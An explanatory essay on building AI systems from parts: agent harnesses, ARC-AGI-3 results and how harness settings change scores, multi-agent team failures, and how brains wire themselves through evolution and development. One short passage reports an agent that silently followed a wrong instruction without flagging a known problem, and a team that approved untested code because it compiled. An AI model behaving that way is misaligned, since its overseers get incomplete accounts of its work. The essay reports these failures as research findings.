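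The fourth difficulty is working out which part caused an error. If the system of Johnson and colleagues gives a wrong answer, the LSTM may have written the wrong program, or one of perhaps fifteen modules may have done its job badly. Backpropagation can trace the error through the modules, but it stops at the program. The LSTM picks the function with the highest score at each step, and a tiny change in the scores usually doesn't change the choice, so there is no gradient to follow. The researchers had to train the LSTM with rewards instead. The reward depends only on whether the final answer was right, so it doesn't show which step was at fault.

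Rewards rarely help early in training, because the LSTM has to write the right program before the modules have learned their functions, and the modules have to learn those functions from programs that may be wrong. Even with only ten functions, a random fifteen-step program would be right about once in a million billion attempts. Johnson and colleagues therefore trained the LSTM on example programs first, then the modules on the programs it wrote, and then both together. This order worked because somebody could write down the right steps for each question. Nobody can list the internal steps for most of what people do, such as judging whether a friend is upset, so engineers can't train the parts separately in this way.

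## Joining finished models through software

Engineers can also leave trained networks unchanged and connect them with ordinary software. The networks exchange text, files and the output of programs, so nobody has to convert one network's internal numbers into another's or trace an error back through both. The drawback is that anything a model computes but doesn't output may never reach the next step.

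An agent, in this sense, is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. The program, called the harness, carries out the actions the model chooses and determines what information is kept from one step to the next.

### One cycle of an agent

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness for playing computer games, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* includes code for a version of the harness.

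The game's screen is a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The harness turns the grid into text and adds a copy to a log. It then sends the model instructions, the current grid and a list of tools. The model may respond with a request, for example to search the log for every move that changed the score. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This continues until the model writes a short list of moves to a file. The harness checks the moves, makes them in the game and records each one in the log, together with the model's plan and the resulting grid.

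In the Strands version, every cycle starts a new conversation. The model keeps its plan, the log and any programs it has saved, but loses the rest of the reasoning behind its last moves. Fox and colleagues had logs of up to 320,000 lines. No model could take in that much at once, so it has to look up what it needs in the log.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

The main test of such systems in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games. The player gets no rules or stated goal and has to discover both by trying things. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and later levels require several ghosts to hold switches open. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and each has at least six levels.

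The score for a level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of actions the player used and h is the number a fairly efficient human tester needed. If h is 10, a player who takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent and one who takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times, and so on. Someone who completes the first three of six levels as efficiently as the human tester, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29 per cent.

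The foundation's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two of about ten testers completed each one, not that a typical person can complete them all. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

The foundation also has 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. In the official test, the model gets no tools and a five-sentence prompt that tells it to win. It returns one action at a time.

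At first the models failed almost completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent and describes what went wrong in 160 recorded attempts. Often a model identified what a button did but didn't connect this with the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six steps that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. Models also misidentified the games as familiar ones such as Tetris. Sometimes they completed a level by luck and applied a wrong theory to the next.

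### Two settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this to the harness. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before each reply and to keep that reasoning in the conversation. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

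The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, a board takes 4,096, so the model could see at most the last 42 boards.

OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the model's private reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, and it reports only the combined effect of the two settings.

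François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

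### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize therefore tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100:

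| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

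The model's weights were the same throughout, so the software accounts for the 37-point difference between the best scores on the two harnesses. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so preserving the rest of the conversation probably accounts for much of the benefit.

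The foundation bases each score on a single run, which may be why Astra did worse with low effort than with none on the Standard harness. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

The model also affects the score. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which combines the effects of a better model and a better harness.

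With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it easily matched human performance on this kind of game. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and real situations are more complicated and open-ended.

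Astra performed as well as it did on the Standard harness partly because it took unusually good notes. It invented a shorthand in which, for example, "retract10 to2" stood for one step of a plan. Precise writing helps a model that has to pass its reasoning to its next step as text.

### Claims for Claude Opus 5

Other developers have reported almost perfect scores with a model that scored much lower in the official test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model a verified score of 30.16 per cent. NVIDIA claims 100 per cent for the same model in its AVO harness, and Strands Agents claims 99.95 per cent in its own harness.

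ARC Prize has not verified either claim, and the scores probably come from different games than the official score does. Strands Agents does not name the set it used but mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. NVIDIA very probably used the public games as well, because ARC Prize runs the semi-private ones itself. ARC Prize describes the outside results for this test on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* as self-reported and drawn from a public set.

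A perfect public score is weaker evidence than a perfect semi-private one, because developers can study the public games while they build a harness. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the games. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game but left it at 0 on a different one.

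It isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as deliberately easier, but ARC Prize calls them harder in its testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games with the official harness, which supports the first description, but this is the result of only one model.

### What a complete record adds

Fox and colleagues provide better evidence about harnesses because they changed one thing at a time. On the public games, they compared agents using the same model with and without the complete log. The log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21 points, depending on the model. They also removed tools one by one. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5.

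| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, but only the ability to read files | 23.1% |
| The log and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all tools | 41.2% |

The agent scored about the same with programming alone as with the log alone, and much better with both. Supporters of the joining premise hope for this kind of gain. A long log helps little if the model can't search it, and programs that analyse the past need a log of it.

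The agents used the combination in ways their short prompt did not prescribe. In one game, the agent wrote a program that simulated the rules it had inferred, then checked those rules by running every logged move through the simulation and comparing the predicted boards with the real ones. In a maze game with two blocks to steer, the agent built a simulator and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100 per cent in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2 per cent without the log.

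Reducing the amount of text the model could hold at once from 244,000 to 64,000 tokens made no clear difference to the agent with the log (44.3 against 41.2 per cent, within the margin of error), but the agent without the log got worse. The log, which was kept outside the model, evidently made up for much of the lost input capacity.

Fox and colleagues had an agent play the dungeon game NetHack and kept its log from one attempt to the next. After five attempts, the best score averaged 24.5 per cent with the log and 13.5 per cent without it. The agent was therefore learning from earlier failures, although its weights never changed.

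The results varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2 per cent with the log, but taking its best run out of five on each game gives 60.1 per cent. So the system could do well on many games but didn't do so reliably, which is a serious problem for any system made of many steps.

### Ten steps in a row

If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99 per cent per step, the figure is about 90 per cent. For a hundred steps, the two figures drop to about 0.6 per cent and 37 per cent.

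This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that a single failure ruins the result. Real failures often have a common cause. Suppose a model misreads its instructions in one task out of twenty and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step still succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and so does the whole chain. For a given success rate per step, a chain succeeds more often when failures occur together than when they are spread over many tasks.

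The second assumption ignores error checking. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one more attempt, which also succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The success rate per step becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and ten steps now succeed together about 89 per cent of the time instead of 60. A modest checker achieves almost as much here as reducing the error rate to a fifth.

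However, the shared cause of errors that helps a chain also makes checking less useful. A second attempt that rests on the same misunderstanding will fail in the same way, and a checker that is a copy of the first model may accept the error because it makes the same one. Checks against facts are safer. For example, the simulated game rules could be checked against logged boards, which came from the game itself and which the model could not alter.

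### Several models working together

A developer can also give the steps to different models, or to several copies of one model with different roles, such as manager, programmer and tester. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues studied records of such teams and identified 14 kinds of failure. Just over 40% of the failures came from how the system was set up, such as when a model ignored its role or repeated finished work. About a third came from problems between models, and the rest came from stopping too early or checking the work badly.

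In one example, an agent read in the documentation that a login required a phone number, but it used an email address as its supervisor had instructed, without mentioning the problem. In another, a team approved a chess program because the code compiled, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess. Better instructions and an added checking step helped, but many failures remained. These failures mean that a shared language is not enough for good coordination. They do not show that language models can't cooperate, since people in organisations make similar mistakes.

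Researchers at Google and their colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, first published in December 2025. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, with the same tools and the same limit on the amount of text. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent.

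Several agents can research different parts of a financial question at the same time. A plan is harder to divide because each agent's work depends on the others' decisions, and the messages they exchange use up text that a single agent could have used to work on the problem. Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately without checking one another multiplied errors 17-fold, while agents under a coordinator multiplied them about fourfold.

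Newer results on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with this. The Arcgentica harness has a main agent that delegates work to four others (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver), which share a database of findings. With Opus 4.6, it scored 39.0 per cent on the public games under the current scoring rules. The harness of Fox and colleagues, which uses a single agent, scored 42.4 per cent with the same model. The harnesses differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra agents lowered the score, but they evidently weren't needed to reach it.

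### Why changing one part changes the rest

Sculley and colleagues at Google warned in 2015 that replacing one part of a machine-learning system with a better one often doesn't improve the whole system, whereas in conventional engineering it usually does. They summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A learned part adapts to whatever it receives, including the errors of other parts, and no written specification records what it has come to rely on.

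Replacing one model in a combined system with a more accurate one can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose three models vote on ten yes-or-no questions. The first is wrong on questions 1, 2 and 3, the second on 4 and 5, and the third on 6 and 7. No two are wrong on the same question, so the majority is right on all ten. A developer then replaces the first model, which was right 70 per cent of the time, with one that is right 80 per cent of the time but wrong on questions 4 and 5. Two models are now wrong on those questions, so the majority gets only eight right.

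A similar problem arises when one model learns to correct another. If the first model always overestimates delivery times by two days, the second learns to subtract two days. When somebody fixes the first model, the second still subtracts two days, so every estimate is two days too short.

OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 shows that a harness can be one of these dependencies. Its models had learned to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and they did badly in a harness that removed it, although nothing in the official interface was broken. A harness can also depend on a particular model. Fox and colleagues note that earlier harnesses for these games were typically tuned to one model. One of them, for GPT-5.5, has a prompt of about 600 lines, and anyone who replaces the model may have to revise it too.

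The joining premise therefore requires that the parts keep working together as the system changes. A system that people use for years will receive new models, tools and kinds of data, and its operators have to retest the whole system after each change. Connections between parts are easier to inspect when they carry text rather than internal numbers, but the parts still depend on one another.

### Whose ability is it?

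If a model fails a task alone but succeeds with a harness, it is debatable whether to credit the model or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed the ten faculties, want to test the whole system. They argue that its parts are hard to separate and that a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. They add that the brain also consists of systems with different functions, yet psychologists credit the person with the result. Their own example of a person with a calculator shows the weakness of this approach, because a tool can raise the score without changing the person.

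Whether Astra's results can fairly be compared with human scores depends on what the harness supplies. People playing an unfamiliar game remember unaided what they were thinking a moment ago. The Provider Adapter restores something like this memory to Astra, so its 99.9 per cent seems reasonable to compare with human results. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the harness of Fox and colleagues, where it wrote separate programs for mazes, combat and moving guards. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Under the equal-tools rule of Burnell and colleagues, a fair comparison would need human players who can program.

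A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of the task. If engineers explain in a prompt how to explore, what to record and how to test a theory, some of the intelligence comes from them. Fox and colleagues' prompt is only about 30 lines long, and the model writes the programs for each game itself. This is stronger evidence for the joining premise than a harness built around particular puzzles, although the search tools and the Python interpreter are not neural networks.

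Techniques can also move from the harness into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain of thought began as a technique that outsiders wrapped around a language model, before OpenAI built it into o1. The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to follow the same path. It gives models no tools in its official test but acknowledges that a company could be running its own tools behind the interface, where the testers can't see them.

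## How evolution and development assemble a brain

Advocates of scaling up and combining existing networks cite the brain as proof that many parts can act as one system, so it matters how those parts become connected. Engineers choose which networks to connect, then design or train the connections. A brain's parts connect without a designer as the animal grows, following inherited rules that evolved gradually over hundreds of millions of years.

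### What a genome can specify

DNA has four bases, so each base pair holds at most two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs and can therefore hold at most 6.2 billion bits, slightly more than a compact disc.

A complete list of the brain's connections would be far longer. The usual estimate is 86 billion neurons, and Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, puts the number of synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another, at about 100 trillion. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36.3 bits, so a list of every synapse's target would need

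100 trillion × 36.3 bits = about 3.6 million billion bits

This is roughly 590,000 times what the genome can hold. Even if the entire genome were such a list, it could cover only about 170 million synapses. Zador does the same calculation with 3 billion base pairs and 100 billion neurons. He puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, although his figures give a factor of about 600,000.

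Better counts would hardly change this result. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows that the figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains, all male. Five female brains in another study averaged 67 billion, and Goriely thinks the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. But identifying one neuron takes 35.8 bits at the bottom of that range and 36.5 at the top. The number of synapses matters more, but even with a tenth as many, the list would be 59,000 times too long. With the full number of synapses, but only 10,000 nearby neurons as possible partners for each neuron, it would still be more than 200,000 times too long.

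Small animals do not have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all possible connections has 302 × 302 = 91,204 entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Zador concludes that the genes of larger animals must encode rules for wiring a brain instead of the wiring itself. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. He uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the narrow channel through which each generation passes on its rules.

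Rules can still transmit quite specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents.

Engineers can pass far more information from one model to the next than parents can pass to a child through the genome. The small Llama 3 model has eight billion weights, which take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, about twenty times the capacity of the human genome. An engineer can copy every bit into the next model.

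### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a few rules could specify a network that works without training. They gave every unit a label of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark the surface of a neuron. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It received the labels of two units and returned the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generated the whole large network.

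The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's imperfect copy became the starting point for the next round. They repeated this 500 times in the experiment with handwritten digits. The table shows how well the generated networks did before any further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct without further training | Correct after ordinary training |
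|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on each task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, its score dropped to that level, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. For a network that played a simple video game, compressing the weights about 3,500-fold hardly reduced the score.

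The bottleneck helped less with learning. The generated networks started ahead but then improved at the same rate as networks that began with random weights. A genome trained on digits even slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Transfer from photographs to house numbers went better, working as well as copying all the trained weights, though the genome contained 92 times fewer numbers. Most of the benefit seems to come from the early layers, which detect general features of images, because transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

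This is good evidence that compact rules can produce useful innate abilities, but weaker evidence of how brains came to have them. Even 3,500-fold compression is far from 590,000-fold, and the tasks were simple. The procedure also wrote what each network had learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used gradient descent for efficiency.

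### Copying a group of cells and changing the copy

Evolution can add a part to the brain by duplicating one that already works. Kebschull, Richman and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar nuclei evolved by repeatedly duplicating a conserved cell-type set*, found evidence of this in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to thinking. The cerebellum sends its output through clusters of neurons called the cerebellar nuclei. Lampreys and other jawless vertebrates have none, sharks and amphibians have one pair, reptiles and birds have two, and mammals have three.

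Kebschull and colleagues measured which genes were active in 4,605 neurons from these clusters in mice, 1,238 in chickens and 4,722 in humans. In mice and chickens, the clusters consisted of smaller units, each with the same basic set of cells: three classes of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active, and two classes of excitatory neurons, which make them more active. The inhibitory neurons were much the same in every unit, while the excitatory ones differed. The researchers infer that evolution repeatedly duplicated the whole set and that the excitatory neurons in the copies then diverged.

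A duplicated part has an advantage over a new one because its growth rules presumably already fit the rest of the brain. In mice, the three pairs of nuclei send fibres to many of the same regions, often to adjacent places within them, so the copies seem to have kept roughly the same connections and shifted them slightly. Artificial networks trained separately don't start with rules for connecting to one another.

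Evolution also changed the proportions of the cells. The outermost human nucleus is 17 times as large as either of the other two, and all the excitatory neurons the researchers found in it belonged to one of the two classes. In mice, that class sends information through the thalamus, preferentially to the sides of the frontal cortex. Kebschull and colleagues suggest that this pathway expanded in humans along with the frontal cortex, but they could not trace the connections in human brains.

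The duplication happened hundreds of millions of years ago, so it can't be observed directly, and the study doesn't establish how development produces the extra copy. According to *Conference Report*, Kebschull's laboratory is still working out how newly formed nuclei become part of brain-wide circuits. This is the most important question for the joining premise.

### Old circuits with new uses

Evolution and learning can also give an existing circuit new functions, often without removing its original one. *Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) describes a family of theories that treat such reuse as a central principle of brain organisation.

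In one version of the idea, described in *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability*, a small local circuit performs one low-level operation that many different abilities use. The article uses this to explain the finding that people's awareness of their own fingers is related to their ability in mathematics. It proposes that both abilities use some of the same circuitry, much as programmers often reuse a software component in a program with a very different purpose.

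Writing is too recent for evolution to have built a brain circuit for reading. *From Action to Cognition* describes a study in which faces activated the left and right sides of a visual region about equally in people who could not read, but activated the right side more strongly in people who could. As people learned to read, reading gradually took over some of the territory on the left that had responded to faces. Reusing a region for a new skill can therefore take capacity from an older one, as sharing weights between tasks can in an artificial network.

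Not everyone accepts reuse as a principle. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010) points out that chemistry, genetics and language also reuse their elements, for reasons specific to each field, and suggests it would be more prudent to regard the cases in the brain as a fortunate convergence of separate phenomena. The individual cases still hold under this objection, but they become weaker evidence for a general method of combining circuits that engineers could copy.

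### How the parts connect

A growing neuron sends out an axon, the fibre that carries its signals. The axon may have to cross much of the brain to reach its target, and molecules on the surfaces of other cells guide it. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of newts and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back, but the newts then looked for food in the wrong direction and did not learn to correct the mistake. The fibres had evidently returned to their old targets even though different ones would have been more useful, as we would expect if chemical labels guided them rather than experience.

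Chemical guidance gets the fibres to roughly the right places, and electrical activity then refines the connections. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 0.7, and three cells in the eye each connect to it with a strength of 0.4. Two of these cells are neighbours and usually fire together, which gives an input of 0.8 and makes the neuron fire. The third usually fires alone and gives only 0.4. If connections strengthen when they help make the neuron fire, and weaken when they are active but the neuron doesn't fire, the neuron keeps its links to the neighbours and loses the third. This rule can sharpen a map of the eye without genes specifying each link. The process can start before birth, because waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the animal can see.

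The developing brain also makes more neurons and synapses than it keeps, then prunes the excess. In the human cortex, the density of synapses peaks in childhood and then declines. Artificial networks tolerate pruning as well, and Shuvaev and colleagues cite research in which removing 90 per cent of the weights hardly reduced accuracy. But they calculate that a list of the sparse connections in the human cortex would still take about 260 terabytes. Pruning alone therefore doesn't get around the genomic bottleneck, but it helps because activity, including activity caused by the outside world, selects which connections survive and so supplies information that the genome lacks.

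These processes let parts adapt to each other while they form. Many neurons die if they do not receive a chemical that their target produces, which helps match the number of incoming fibres to the size of the target. Kebschull and colleagues mention a similar mechanism in the cerebellum, where the number of excitatory neurons in the nuclei controls the size of the cortex that sends signals to them. A mutation that enlarges one part can therefore enlarge its partner without a second mutation.

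Early in development, even brain tissue from different species can join into one brain. In 1988 Balaban, Teillet and Le Douarin reported transplanting brain tissue from quail embryos into chicken embryos. Some of the resulting chickens crowed in a quail-like pattern. The transplanted tissue had not yet formed its connections, so it could grow them together with the rest of the chicken's brain.

Biologists know many of these mechanisms but can't yet explain how they together produce a working brain. *Complex computation from developmental priors* calls it a "mystery" how development turns a genome into circuits suited to particular tasks.

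### Tinkering with a living animal

In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. In his account, an engineer begins with a plan and chooses or designs parts to suit it (summarised in the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Francois Jacob (1920-2013)*). A tinkerer often has no long-term project and gives his materials "unexpected functions" (quoted on an Oregon State University blog). Jacob also thought engineers could start afresh, and he points out in a later book that the light bulb does not descend from the candle (quoted on the biology blog Sandwalk, 2008).

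Evolution modifies existing structures, so anatomy still shows traces of earlier forms. The nerve that controls most of the muscles of the larynx runs from the brain down into the chest, around a large artery, and back up to the throat. In a giraffe, this detour is several metres long. The route was direct in fish-like ancestors and grew longer as the neck did, because no small change would have moved the nerve to the other side of the artery.

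Natural selection also severely limits how brains can evolve, because each change has to produce an animal that survives and reproduces. A lineage can't go through several generations of bad brains to reach a better design. *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (Voudouris, Barron and colleagues, 2025) argues that although a large change in the structure of nervous systems may allow descendants to evolve new abilities much later, those benefits can't explain why the change spread in the first place.

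The same constraint applies as each animal grows up, because it needs a working brain long before the brain is finished. Shuvaev and colleagues express this in a simple model, in which the chance p of being alive changes at each step according to

new p = p × [1 − α(1 − c)]

Here c is the share of decisions the animal gets right, and α sets how dangerous mistakes are. With α = 0.1, an animal that gets 94 per cent of its decisions right from birth has about a 94 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. An animal that has not yet begun to learn and gets only 10 per cent right has a 39 per cent chance.

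The model explains why innate ability is valuable, but Shuvaev and colleagues admit that it does not explain why young mammals, whose parents can protect them from the consequences of their errors, are helpless for so long. Zador adds that learning is advantageous when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

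### Why wiring forms modules

Brains consist partly of modules, groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and fewer to the outside. Duplication encourages this pattern because it copies a densely connected unit as a whole. The energy that wiring requires is another likely cause. *Building Artificial Neural Circuits for Domain-General Cognition* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, 2023) explains that connections take energy to build, maintain and use, especially over long distances. Connecting every region of a large brain to every other would take too much energy, so the brain has strong local connections and a limited number of hubs that link the modules.

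Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested the effect of wiring costs in a simulation published in 2013. They evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect certain patterns on each side. When only performance determined which networks reproduced, the connections stayed tangled. When the researchers also favoured networks with lower connection costs, many split into a left and a right module whose results were combined near the output. These networks also performed better and adapted faster to new tasks.

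Modules can thus evolve without any direct reward for modularity. However, the task had two separate halves, so a modular solution existed, whereas a task like planning a meal is harder to divide into separate parts.

In another study from 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues gave each unit of a recurrent network a position in three-dimensional space. Training rewarded correct answers on a simple task but penalised strong connections between distant units. If the penalty is the weight times the distance, a weight of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.5 between neighbours and 2 between units four steps apart. A further term accounted for how easily signals could spread through the whole network. The trained networks were sparsely connected and, according to a review by Achterberg and colleagues, shared many structural and functional features with brains. They developed this organisation through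 training alone, which suggests that similar pressures can produce it without evolution.

Voudouris and colleagues built certain structural features into networks and measured whether these helped the networks tell if strings of 12 letters obeyed an artificial grammar. The grammars had seven levels of complexity. The table gives the percentage of new strings classified correctly, as estimated by a statistical model that allows for differences such as network size.

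| Grammar | Feedforward | Basic recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest: only certain short sequences may occur | 96.5% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Sequences must repeat the right number of times | 86.8% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| Most complex: letters in three parts of the string must match | 92.8% | 93.2% | 96.5% |

Gated recurrent networks outperformed the feedforward networks on every grammar, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Basic recurrent networks did worse than feedforward ones on most grammars, which Voudouris and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They compare this difficulty to a barrier that evolution has to cross before a new structure becomes beneficial.

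They describe the overall pattern as a transition in cognitive performance, but the gains were modest, at less than four points. The fixed length of the strings may have kept the gains small, since a feedforward network could receive each whole string at once. Delétang and colleagues found larger gaps in their tests, on sequences longer than those used in training.

Dividing the hidden layers into two separate streams did not help, and it made recurrent networks perform slightly worse. This is consistent with the result of Clune and colleagues, because their modules matched the two halves of the task, while Voudouris and colleagues imposed a division that had no particular connection to the grammars. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that separate streams may need additional mechanisms to coordinate them.

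### Engineers compared with evolution

The most important difference for the joining premise is that the parts of a brain develop together. They exchange signals as they form, adjust their sizes and connections to one another, and work in the same body throughout life. The nearest equivalent in engineering is joint training. Connecting finished networks is more like joining parts of two adult brains, which has no precedent in nature. Achterberg and colleagues note that engineers increasingly build large systems from existing trained models, and they argue that designing the links deserves as much thought as choosing the models. One example they give is a system that merges vision and language gradually through bridge layers, which performed better than earlier networks.

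Evolution also searches blindly. Genes vary without any calculation of which change would improve behaviour, and the variants that leave more descendants spread. Zador writes that this search could succeed only by drawing on the experience of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can avoid blind search when they adjust the weights of a given architecture, because they can use gradient descent. They have less of an advantage in choosing the architecture, because they do much of that by trial and error too, as with the ratio of recurrent to attention layers.

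Engineers can discard a layout, test a part alone, or spend a year on a version that does not work. They replaced recurrent networks with transformers in a few years, whereas vertebrates still have a nerve that detours around an artery. Evolution lacks this freedom to redesign, but every successful change has already worked with all the other parts of a complete animal in a real environment. Engineers who improve parts separately may discover only at the end that the parts don't work together.

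The precedent supports the modification premise fairly well for the later stages of evolution. Zador finds no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental biological principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, copying, enlarging and repurposing existing parts was enough to get from an early mammal to a person. Like the 2017 argument about monkeys, this leaves open whether today's networks have reached a comparable starting point. Zador thought in 2019 that the networks of the time had not.

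Zador also argued that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Later results, such as GPT-6 Astra's on unfamiliar games, count against this for some tasks, because nobody modeled Astra on a brain. His argument is stronger for matching the brain's mechanisms, and perhaps for physical skills such as catching prey, than for matching human performance in general.

The brain supports part of the joining premise, because it shows that specialised parts can share information and control. It doesn't show that parts with separate histories could do so after a little extra work, because the brain did not evolve by joining such parts. Researchers also dispute how specialised the brain's parts are to begin with, since much of the cortex has a similar structure and can take on functions it doesn't normally perform when its inputs change.

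## Whether the brain is one general learner or many specialised parts

If most of the brain uses one learning method, AI researchers who have a good learning method mostly need to scale it up and train it on the right data. If the brain instead contains hundreds of distinct designs, they mostly need to find those designs and get them to work together.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that regions of an adult brain do different things, but they disagree about where the differences come from. A brain scan of an adult can't settle this, because learning can also produce specialised parts, as it did in the recurrent network that developed clusters while training on 20 laboratory tasks.

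### A cortex that looks the same everywhere

The case for a general learner starts with the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. Hubel and Wiesel (1979), in *Brain Mechanisms of Vision*, estimate that about 100,000 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of its surface. The cortex has about six layers, which differ greatly from one another, but each layer looks much the same from place to place.

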